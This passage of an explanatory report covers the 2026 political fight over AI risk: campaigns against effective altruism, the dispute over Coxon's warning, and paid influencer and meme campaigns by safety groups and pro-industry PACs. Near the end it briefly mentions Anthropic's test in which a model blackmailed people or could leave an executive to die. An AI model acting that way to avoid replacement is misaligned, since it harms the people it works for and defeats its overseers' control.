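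David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, supplied the best-known phrase in November 2025, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune, 10 November 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI journalism, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz.

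Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the gap on "propaganda money". This inference is weak because Pew's surveys found concern about AI especially widespread across high-income countries, and far less of this money has been spent in most of them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular pro-EA blog, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concern. The content analyses support him, since existential risk accounts for about 3% of articles on AI.

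Conservative outlets soon added their own versions. In December 2025 the Daily Caller News Foundation published *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, an opinion piece in which James Erwin compared the movement to hippies who wanted America to give up its nuclear weapons. In an investigation published on 14 May 2026, the New York Post called EA "cult-like" and said it had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms. The blog Awesome Capital reposted the investigation as *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026).

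The effective altruism label became much more prominent after Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the pseudonymous conservative researcher DataRepublican writes that right-wing influencers on X suspected a campaign, began tracing the funding of nonprofits such as the AI evaluation group METR, and kept finding the words "effective altruism". Later that month, official Defense Department accounts posted "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Sacks had already been attacking EA for almost a year and DataRepublican's circle for weeks, although The New Republic credits the "seemingly unprompted" post with starting the fight.

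The White House memo dates from the week before 27 September. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a report for the Spanish news agency EFE, cites Axios for the memo's description of EA as alarmist, globalist and cultish. The chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir compared EA to Marxism. By 9 November, AFP was quoting "wacky cult" from the New York Post, "The AI Doomsday Cartel" from the Daily Caller, and the memo's complaint that EA would save "shrimp over families".

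### Shrimp and families

The phrase about shrimp exaggerates a real disagreement. Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed animals, and according to DataRepublican, farms kill between 400 billion and a trillion shrimp a year. With numbers this large, even a small chance that shrimp suffer can make their welfare look like an important cause. Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate how much different animals can feel compared with humans. DataRepublican turned those estimates into an exchange rate of 32 shrimp to one human, while admitting that the researchers say they are not ranking the worth of lives.

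The part about families is more accurate. Under Singer's drowning-child argument, a stranger's child has the same claim to our help as a neighbour's. In an editorial that the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist accepts that the movement's moral arithmetic gives too little weight to duties such as looking after one's family. But someone who takes the 10% pledge still has 90% of their income for their family and everything else. Pledgers also gave only 12% of their 2025 donations to help animals of any kind.

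### The ties that exist

The Standard's explainer lists the personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once the roommate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. AFP adds that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the effective altruism movement. Anthropic's early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who is one of the largest donors to work on AI risk.

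Money from the same circle also paid for research at universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference, said that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today. He probably overstates their role, but EA's defenders and critics broadly agree that its donors mattered a great deal to the field. The Economist points out that effective altruists also helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, and that by creating rival laboratories they probably accelerated the technology they feared. The "doom" label hides this, because some of the people it covers build the most powerful models in the world.

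Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment but that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. The figures for past giving support him. *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer's reply to the Trump administration, cites GiveWell's total of more than $2.6 billion for the charities it recommends, which GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives.

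| Period | Global health and poverty | AI and other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| All years so far | Over $2.6 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends (Singer) | Over $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI, up to late 2025 (Roytburg) |
| 2025, gifts from people who took the 10% pledge | 48% | 14% |
| 2026 | Over $175 million from Moskovitz to GiveWell (Awesome Capital) | Over $1 billion planned for AI safety, policy and advocacy (Townhall) |

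The columns are not exactly comparable. Many people who give through GiveWell would not call themselves effective altruists, and Weiss-Blatt's total includes money from donors such as Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz's gift to GiveWell is only part of his spending on global health.

The figure in the bottom row could make Robinson's claim out of date. It comes from Townhall, which opposes AI regulation and gives no source for it, and it refers to planned spending. If the figure is right, the network around Moskovitz will spend about as much on AI in one year as Weiss-Blatt counted in all the years before. Robinson's claim would still be true of the past, but it might well be wrong about the movement's largest funder in 2026.

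### Did the network stage Coxon's warning?

On 24 September the online magazine Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY., whose clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been working with Coxon as his warning spread. The magazine had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, and two people with direct knowledge confirmed the arrangement. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) compares this report with an exchange on Fox News the same day. Coxon replied "Not at all" when the host, Bret Baier, asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out".

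If the report is right, that answer was misleading. Coxon made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and that he then asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

The conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review made the charge most fully in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October. The article's best evidence is the timing of Coxon's post on X, which went up 18 minutes after The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted him within 15 minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and the general counsel of Encode AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for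 AI regulation. The three may have followed a link from the Journal's article, but it seems more likely that somebody had told them to expect the post.

The rest of the case is much weaker. The Stanford Review treats the whole summer as one operation, from the break-in at Hugging Face, through an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in August, to Amodei's essay of 12 September calling for a slowdown. The links between these events are old jobs, shared donors, marriages, former relationships and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such ties are to be expected in a small field funded by a few donors, whether or not anyone was giving orders. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, but he had also dismissed the Coxon affair as a "psyop", which would be odd if he were part of the operation.

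The same method of mapping connections works just as well on EA's critics. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir. Sacks edited The Stanford Review as a student and worked with Thiel at PayPal, and the founder of Pirate Wires has worked at Thiel's venture capital firm. Someone could draw a persuasive map of these ties, but it would not show that any of them are lying about EA. Thiel would also appear on a map of EA's connections, since The New Republic lists him among the people who have publicly embraced and funded parts of the movement.

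Coxon's own account is consistent with some planning. A second Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reports that he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Those people quickly amplified him, and some of their groups have funders linked to EA. But he said in the other Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times that the public reaction was "not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

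He is probably right. The network that helped him had been trying for years to get this much attention. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestselling book and Kokotajlo had a film with millions of views, yet Soares said that the message "never broke containment until now". Organisers can arrange a first interview and a few early reposts, but they probably could not have made Jimmy Kimmel and 27 members of Congress take an interest, since they would likely have done so before September 2026.

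### Was he sincere?

Proof of coordination would not settle whether Coxon meant what he said, because people can coordinate a campaign they believe in. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* makes the same distinction, noting that Pirate Wires had not shown that Coxon's warnings were fabricated. It also names the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, one of EA's harshest critics, as another DEY. client, so hiring the firm is poor evidence of belonging to EA.

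The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thinks that Coxon's fear is heartfelt but that he was a long-time doomer who entered the industry and chose his moment to speak. Several facts about Coxon fit this theory. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, as a schoolboy and spent years among London's rationalists. Townhall says he also received a $20,000 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022.

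His career fits it less well. At OpenAI he worked on pretraining, the stage that makes models more capable, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. A friend who thought the work was dangerous urged him to change jobs, but he stayed. He seems more like someone who had known the arguments for years and acted on them late. In either case, a $20,000 scholarship from four years earlier is an unconvincing motive for giving up his Anthropic shares.

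### People who warn without any tie to EA

Singer notes that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in the 1950s that machines might get beyond human control. Turing died decades before anyone used the name "effective altruism". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped make modern AI possible, came to fear it after long careers in research. Governments appointed the experts on the UN's AI panel.

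Conservatives also warn about AI. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First that asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* alleges that Humans First grew out of EA. Perhaps it did, but if the network includes Bannon, who has no evident interest in EA causes such as shrimp welfare, the label is too broad to distinguish one group from another. Adelstein replied to Sacks that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious is no argument against it.

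### Why one label is so useful

Reporters explaining who is behind a warning about AI have to deal with dozens of groups that disagree with one another. Soares's institute wants companies to stop building superintelligence, Anthropic is trying to build it safely, and Encode AI lobbies for laws. Reporters can use the label "effective altruism" to present them all as one movement with a philosophy, billionaires and a convicted fraudster. The movement is also easy to document because effective altruists argue in public under their own names and their largest funder publishes its grants, so it gets more of this coverage than a network that hid its funding would.

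Opponents can use the EA label to shift the argument from AI to the people who worry about it. The Economist wrote that critics of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". Few Americans can say what EA is, so its opponents have a good chance of defining it first. Critics on both the left and the right can use the label. A New York Post article called EA progressive but also quoted the philosopher Brian Leiter, who thinks technology billionaires love EA because it never mentions raising their taxes. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of using global poverty to attract people and then moving them on to AI.

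The New York Post also applied the effective altruism label loosely. It wrote that the 80 journalists in its article "all hail from foundations that have ties to EA foundations", a description that seems to cover Pulitzer Center and Omidyar Network reporters as well as Tarbell's. The supposed doom network therefore includes the Pulitzer Center, which has itself accused Big Tech of spreading tales of extinction. The article also criticises the columnist Ezra Klein for recommending GiveWell, whose charities mostly prevent deaths from diseases such as malaria. Adelstein's blog post in response, *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, claims that one Google search would disprove many of the article's central points.

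Nobody can answer for the movement, because it has no leader or spokesperson. Robinson's centre supports it without directing it, and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP he was glad of this even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". One drawback is that opponents can choose whoever sounds strangest to represent the movement. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls EA a "secular cult" and illustrates the movement with a 2015 article in which William MacAskill and Amanda Askell, now Anthropic's in-house philosopher, argued that killing wild predators might reduce animal suffering. No official body exists to say that this isn't EA policy. But the loose structure can also help people with real ties to the movement, who can say they don't belong to it. Critics are right to look at what such people fund and whom they work with, as well as what they call themselves.

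In the autumn of 2026, Robinson treated the attention as a chance to explain EA. He told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them" and that the movement could describe its reasoning better. Singer at first took the Pentagon's post for satire, and asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

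### Has the public made the connection?

No published poll shows whether ordinary Americans now associate EA with AI doom. The autumn surveys covered AI's dangers, AI companies and regulation, but not effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' latest figures are from early 2025, before the administration's attacks. The attacks also can't explain why Republicans worry less about AI than they did in 2023, since most of that change came before the Pentagon or the White House had commented on EA.

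Rethink Priorities could test whether the coverage has had an effect by repeating its survey. If it has, more people should be able to explain EA, and more of their explanations should mention AI, cults or Anthropic. Republicans' reactions would be especially informative, because few of them disliked the description of EA they read in 2025, and most had presumably never heard a politician mention it.

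## Who pays influencers to talk about AI?

Nonprofits that fear an AI catastrophe pay creators to warn about it. Political groups with money from AI investors pay creators to praise American AI or attack its critics. The nonprofits have mostly identified themselves as sponsors, but people who saw the pro-industry posts often couldn't tell who was paying, or that anyone was. Nobody knows how much either side has spent on creators, because most payments don't appear in public records.

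When an AI company pays a creator to demonstrate its chatbot, that is ordinary advertising, and American rules clearly require the creator to disclose the deal. Payments for opinions are harder to judge, such as paying a creator to say that AI might wipe out humanity or that China must not win the AI race.

### Nonprofits that sponsor warnings

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers for a ban on superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, one paid collaboration on another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, YouTube star Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million.

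Paying creators is a change of strategy. Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This produced plenty of experts but little public interest. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Safety groups have mostly approached science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers.

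The Future of Life Institute spends more than this on conventional advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) says the institute "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, called this an $8 million campaign, although that sum was only an upper limit, and reported that $1.2 million was going to television, streaming and online ads in the state. The ads praise the hands that built America and say a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. The announcement discusses jobs and children but doesn't mention extinction or influencers.

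The institute pays creators through a different programme, its digital media accelerator, which has funded 30 projects since 2025. The programme's planned budget is $100,000 a month, according to its application form, or $1.2 million a year, the same as the advertising budget for North Carolina alone. Some of the videos that such groups support cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have behaved unexpectedly, without discussing extinction.

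### Courses for creators

Other programmes train creators instead of buying particular videos. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts in that time to be about AI's effects on society. The Inquirer's reporter met about a dozen fellows in Berkeley, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about romance novels. A fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, talks mainly about AI and jobs.

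Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long bootcamp of the same name, held in July 2026. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into Lighthaven, a converted Berkeley hotel that the rationalists use as a conference centre and clubhouse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, paid part of the cost. The creators lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and organisers sent home anyone who missed the midnight deadline. The video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. If everyone had lasted the month, they would have posted about 1,800 videos.

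The organisers tried hard to convince the fellows that they didn't have to post about AI, reasoning that creators who stay themselves will build audiences that trust them. The trial by Chmel and colleagues gives this some support, since mainly non-political creators persuaded about as well as political ones. But most of the bootcamp's fellows had yet to build an audience.

This freedom doesn't make the bootcamp neutral. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said that it is really hard to run a fellowship that isn't an indoctrination camp, and that anyone who doesn't try to avoid this will run one by accident. The fellows spent the month among people who worry about extinction, and Yudkowsky was one of the visitors. Another organiser, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said it was also valuable to have connections with large creators they had helped: "If we ever need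 to call on them, then we can." Suppose a fellow has a million followers in 2028 and agrees to make a video about AI risk. Nobody will have paid for the video or written its script, so she will have nothing to disclose, but the free month in Berkeley may be why she makes it. Critics of the Tarbell fellowships for journalists made a similar point about influence that comes before any article.

### The dispute over Hank Green's videos

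Hank Green has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels, according to Fortune (2026), though many people will subscribe to more than one. In autumn 2025 he interviewed Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel, without a sponsor. He also presented the SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI*, which ControlAI paid for. Critics objected to both videos, but more strongly to the sponsored one.

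Carl Brown, of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, answered with the video *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI*. He disputed the episode's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project and argued that industry propaganda uses hypothetical extinction to distract people from problems such as disinformation. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a longer attack published on fromjason.xyz, argued that "sponsor" was too weak a word, because most sponsors put an advertisement inside a video the creator would have made anyway, whereas this whole video was the advertisement.

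The blogger's best evidence is that Green left out the word "extinction" when he read out the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The video's description left it out too, although the ControlAI page it sent viewers to used the word three times. A viewer who signed up to support action against a vaguer danger had therefore not heard what the campaign was mainly about. The blogger guessed that Green might have been embarrassed, or might have wanted to spare people anxiety or get them to click before they asked questions. But the blogger had no evidence of who cut the word, so we don't know whether the sponsor asked for it.

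Some of his other points are wrong or weak. He wrote, following Brown, that Green had confused the 2023 statement with a different one that Nobel laureates signed. But Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement and won Nobel prizes the next year, so Green's description was correct. Brown also said ControlAI felt like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry", which is hard to reconcile with its campaign for a ban on what the leading companies are trying to build. The blogger argued more plausibly that licences for AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from free, open models, since small developers would find licences harder to get. But investors in the industry have spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates who favour lighter regulation, which would be strange if ControlAI were working for them.

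In a statement to the Inquirer, Green said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It*. He also said that he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but that he was a very optimistic person. The statement makes it hard to call him a convert, but it strengthens the complaint about the sponsored episode, because many SciShow viewers trust his judgment and would reasonably have taken the title *We've Lost Control of AI* as his opinion.

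In the summer of 2026, in a dispute unrelated to ControlAI, his fans accused him of using AI to write a script. He apologised and said he would make fewer videos.

### Build American AI

The best-funded group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but must report its donors). Its donors, including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $50 million by February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. Its election ads usually avoid AI and discuss issues such as the economy and immigration, a method that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024.

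The arguments about AI itself come from its offshoot, Build American AI, a political nonprofit that need not name its donors. Before the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. By the end of 2025 the group had received $500,000 from the super PAC, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It also spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up to help America "beat China", then described the 500,000 people on its list as grassroots supporters.

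WIRED revealed that Build American AI was also paying influencers, in two phases. In the first, lifestyle influencers posted about family routines or productivity and added some praise for American AI. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, called for investment in American technology in a post on 1 April. The post was labelled as advertising but didn't name the advertiser. By the time the Russian investigative site The Insider looked at it for *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* ("An American nonprofit paid for a social media campaign in support of AI"), somebody had added a line about being proud to work with Build American AI.

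In the second phase, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. In the sample script, the creator says she has just found out that China is trying hard to overtake America. If it succeeds, she says, China might get her data, her children's data and jobs that belong in the United States, so she is on Team USA. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the agencies encouraged creators to talk about AI while cooking or looking after children. Some creators turned the offer down because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to put politics into lifestyle videos.

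OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to either group and had given them no money or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. These denials are compatible with the donations, since Brockman gave his own money. Viewers still can't tell whose money paid for a given video.

AI companies fund both sides of the political fight over AI regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, which pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who want stricter oversight. Transformer pointed out that Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a company worth $380 billion.

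| Who pays | Sum | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million raised by February 2026, up to $125 million planned | Support for candidates (Los Angeles Times) |
| Build American AI | At least $10 million planned by spring 2026 | Ads about AI policy (Axios) |
| Build American AI | $5,000 a video offered | TikTok videos about China (The Insider) |
| Public First | $20 million pledged by Anthropic, $50 million target | Support for candidates (Los Angeles Times) |
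| Future of Life Institute | Up to $8 million | Ads, starting in five states (Hardin) |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month planned | Grants for videos and other content (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |

The rows measure different things, so adding them up would make little sense. But on both sides, the known payments to creators are small compared with the money for elections and conventional ads.

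### Anonymous memes and tracked links

In July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in Nevada, a meme page called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X. At first it posted generic jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning publicly, the page switched to AI and began arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", an account that presented itself as a man who had quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston allege that Leading the Future has ties to several such accounts, which parody its opponents with lewd and offensive memes. If they are right, at least one of the worried people the memes mocked may have been fictional. The timing alone can't prove this, since many real people also began arguing about the industry's political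 spending in October.

The evidence about a marketing firm called Urban Legend is more detailed. In November 2026 Philip Dowdell of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI safety, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in Model Republic. He found that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid for more than a year to promote mostly pro-industry articles, in at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Some articles defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts had no sign of a sponsor. One was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI.

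Dowdell reached this conclusion by following influencers' links. Clicking an influencer's shortened link sent the reader almost instantly through a site called mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article. Many of the links led to web addresses that named Urban Legend as the source of the click. In its 2023 terms, Urban Legend promises creators a fee for each tracked action, such as a click or a sign-up. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to the firm.

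This is fairly strong evidence linking the posts to Urban Legend, but weaker evidence that each influencer was paid for each post, and weaker still about who the client was. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* first says that AI industry groups had "paid them all", but later acknowledges that nothing conclusively linked Nvidia to the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment, but according to the Midas Project, the day after it contacted the firm, influencers' new links went through a different domain. TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* puts the influencers' combined following at about 14 million, but the number of people who saw any of these posts is unknown.

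The clients didn't all want the same thing. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", although OpenAI's president helps to fund Leading the Future. Influencers also defended chip sales to China the same year that Build American AI offered $5,000 for videos about the Chinese threat. Supporters of the sales had an argument that reconciled the two positions, that American chips would keep dominating the market if China bought them.

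Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with links to David Sacks. In September, Schachtel complained that TIME had not disclosed Tarbell's funding of its reporters. By his own standard, readers should have known that influencers were probably being paid to promote his work, though Dowdell's findings don't make his complaint wrong.

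The Midas Project had suspected something similar in January, when conservative influencers suddenly turned against a bill by the Republican congressman Brian Mast that would have given Congress a check on exports of advanced AI chips. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes posts that seemed to follow one script and started the day after President Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips. The group later found that one participant recruited for Influenceable, another firm that pays for posts. It acknowledged in Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that this was "not a smoking gun", since people who take such work may also join a campaign for free.

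Most of the evidence about hidden campaigns comes from one organisation with a strong view of AI, the Midas Project. Model Republic belongs to it, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, co-wrote the article about the meme accounts. WIRED's report on the $5,000 offers didn't depend on the group. The Midas Project also pays Woodhouse to make videos, but he disclosed this in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, his first video for the group, whereas the influencers on X left out such disclosures. I trust the link data, which Dowdell published and anyone can check, more than the group's guesses about motives.

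### What American creators must disclose

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires influencers to disclose clearly any "material connection" to a company whose product they promote, including gifts as well as money. The rule doesn't cover political content. According to *PAID PER POST* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation by the partisan newsletter Coffee & Covid, one progressive influencer received $750 from a super PAC and posted a video celebrating its candidate's victory without mentioning the payment. The newsletter also reports that a marketing agency told a Michigan TikToker that "disclosure is not required" for paid videos about rising costs, but she refused the job.

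Election law requires only partial disclosure. A company that buys a television ad against a bill must say in the ad who paid for it, and a super PAC must report its spending to the Federal Election Commission, but neither rule requires a label on an influencer's post. The public report may also show only a payment to an agency, which pays a second agency, which pays the creator. In California's race for governor, Tom Steyer's campaign money passed through three firms before it reached one influencer. Reporters could trace it because California requires campaigns to report payments at each level, which no other state does.

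A video about Team USA sells no product, so the FTC's rules probably don't apply to it, and if it names no candidate, most election rules don't either. Platforms have their own policies, and TikTok's doesn't allow brands to pay creators for political content, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. A $5,000 video about the Chinese threat would seem to break that rule, but TikTok could enforce it only if it knew that somebody had paid for the video.

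Even an accurate sponsorship label may not tell viewers who funds the sponsor. Strahle's edited post now names Build American AI, but the law doesn't require Build American AI to name its donors. The same problem can arise with groups that warn about AI. The blogger who attacked Green's episode could see that ControlAI had paid for it, but he complained that he couldn't find out who funded ControlAI.

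### The two sides by the same criteria

| Campaign | Who controlled the content | Could viewers see who paid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's SciShow episode | Unclear | Yes | Left out "extinction" |
| Future of Life Institute's ads | The institute | Yes | Mostly slogans |
| Frame Fellowship | The creators, with a quota of AI topics | The programme is public | Varies by creator |
| "Plz Don't Kill Us" | The creators, on any subject | The programme is public | Rule against careless misinformation |
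| Build American AI's influencers | Agencies suggested scripts | Not always | Sample script exaggerates |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Influencers posted set links | Rarely | Some linked articles were themselves sponsored |

The trained creators had the most editorial freedom, and Build American AI's influencers probably had the least. Sponsors on either side may ask for more than we know, because a creator who accepts a script has no reason to disclose it. WIRED learned about the $5,000 offers from an agency employee and from creators who had received them. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, refused a scripted offer in September 2026. Refusals like hers are one of the few ways the public learns that such scripts exist.

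The nonprofits that warn about AI have clearly been better at naming the funder, but people on that side may also have used hidden payments. Three of the articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted took a cautious view of AI. Somebody probably paid for those posts, but we don't know who.

Both sides have had problems with accuracy. In the Team USA script, a mother says she has "just learned" something that an agency sent her. The script's main claim is also doubtful. China could lead the world in AI without getting any American child's data. It could get that data if the child used a Chinese app, but that is already possible.

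On the other side, Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety, told the Inquirer that his video on Anthropic's blackmail test flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail further into the study, and the video got 10 million views. The study includes a test in which a model could leave an executive to die, but Anthropic called that set-up extremely contrived. Spartz's first title described the main finding more fairly.

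## What does it cost to reach people, and does attention lead to action?

A good video about AI safety can cost less than a dollar per hour of viewing, far less than a television advertisement. Researchers know much less about what viewers do next. Counts of the emails, volunteers or signatures that campaigns prompted are usually small compared with the audiences, and most were reported by the campaigners themselves.

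### The viewer-minute

In September 2025 two people who help to fund videos about AI safety tried to work out which channels gave the best value. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, called their estimate early work on a "GiveWell for AI safety". Chen works at Manifund, a platform that pays for some of these videos, and Abramovitch chooses some of its grants, so neither was a disinterested judge. Their formula is:

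Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one person watching for one minute. The other three are judgments.

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more money, talent or influence. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though one made up only of the US president might score a billion.
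- Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known YouTuber on AI safety. If a funder would swap three minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, it scores a third.
- Alignment is how close the message is to the one the funder most wants to spread. It runs from 1 down to −1 for the opposite message.

Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen counted unpaid work as a cost, because the creator could have earned money elsewhere, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

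### One film, several answers

The film about *AI 2027* on the AI in Context channel cost about $126,000 ($50,750 in direct spending and about $75,200 of staff time). By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views, and the average view lasted 29% of its running time of about 32.5 minutes. That comes to about 84 million viewer-minutes, or about 670 per dollar.

Suppose two funders rate the same film using the same viewing data. One scores the audience at 4, the fidelity at 0.5 and the alignment at 0.75. These multiply to 1.5, which gives 1,000 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A more sceptical funder might choose 2, 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.3 and give 200.

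The factual inputs also changed. 80,000 Hours, which made the film, later valued its staff's time more highly and put the total cost at about $160,000, which lowers the raw figure to 525 per dollar. The film also looked about half as cost-effective in September as in December, because Abramovitch and Chen's spreadsheet implied about 4.5 million views in September, half the December figure.

### Checking the Super Bowl comparison

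Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They calculated that paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and promoting a video on YouTube would buy about 8.

A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost $8 million in 2025 and reached 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, which they rounded to 8. They then multiplied by 3 because Americans are richer and more influential than the average person, which gave 24 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The multiplier is a guess. Abramovitch later suggested that income alone would justify about 7 for an average American, which would raise the advertisement's figure to about 50. The good channels would still be ahead, and including the cost of making the advertisement would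 widen the gap.

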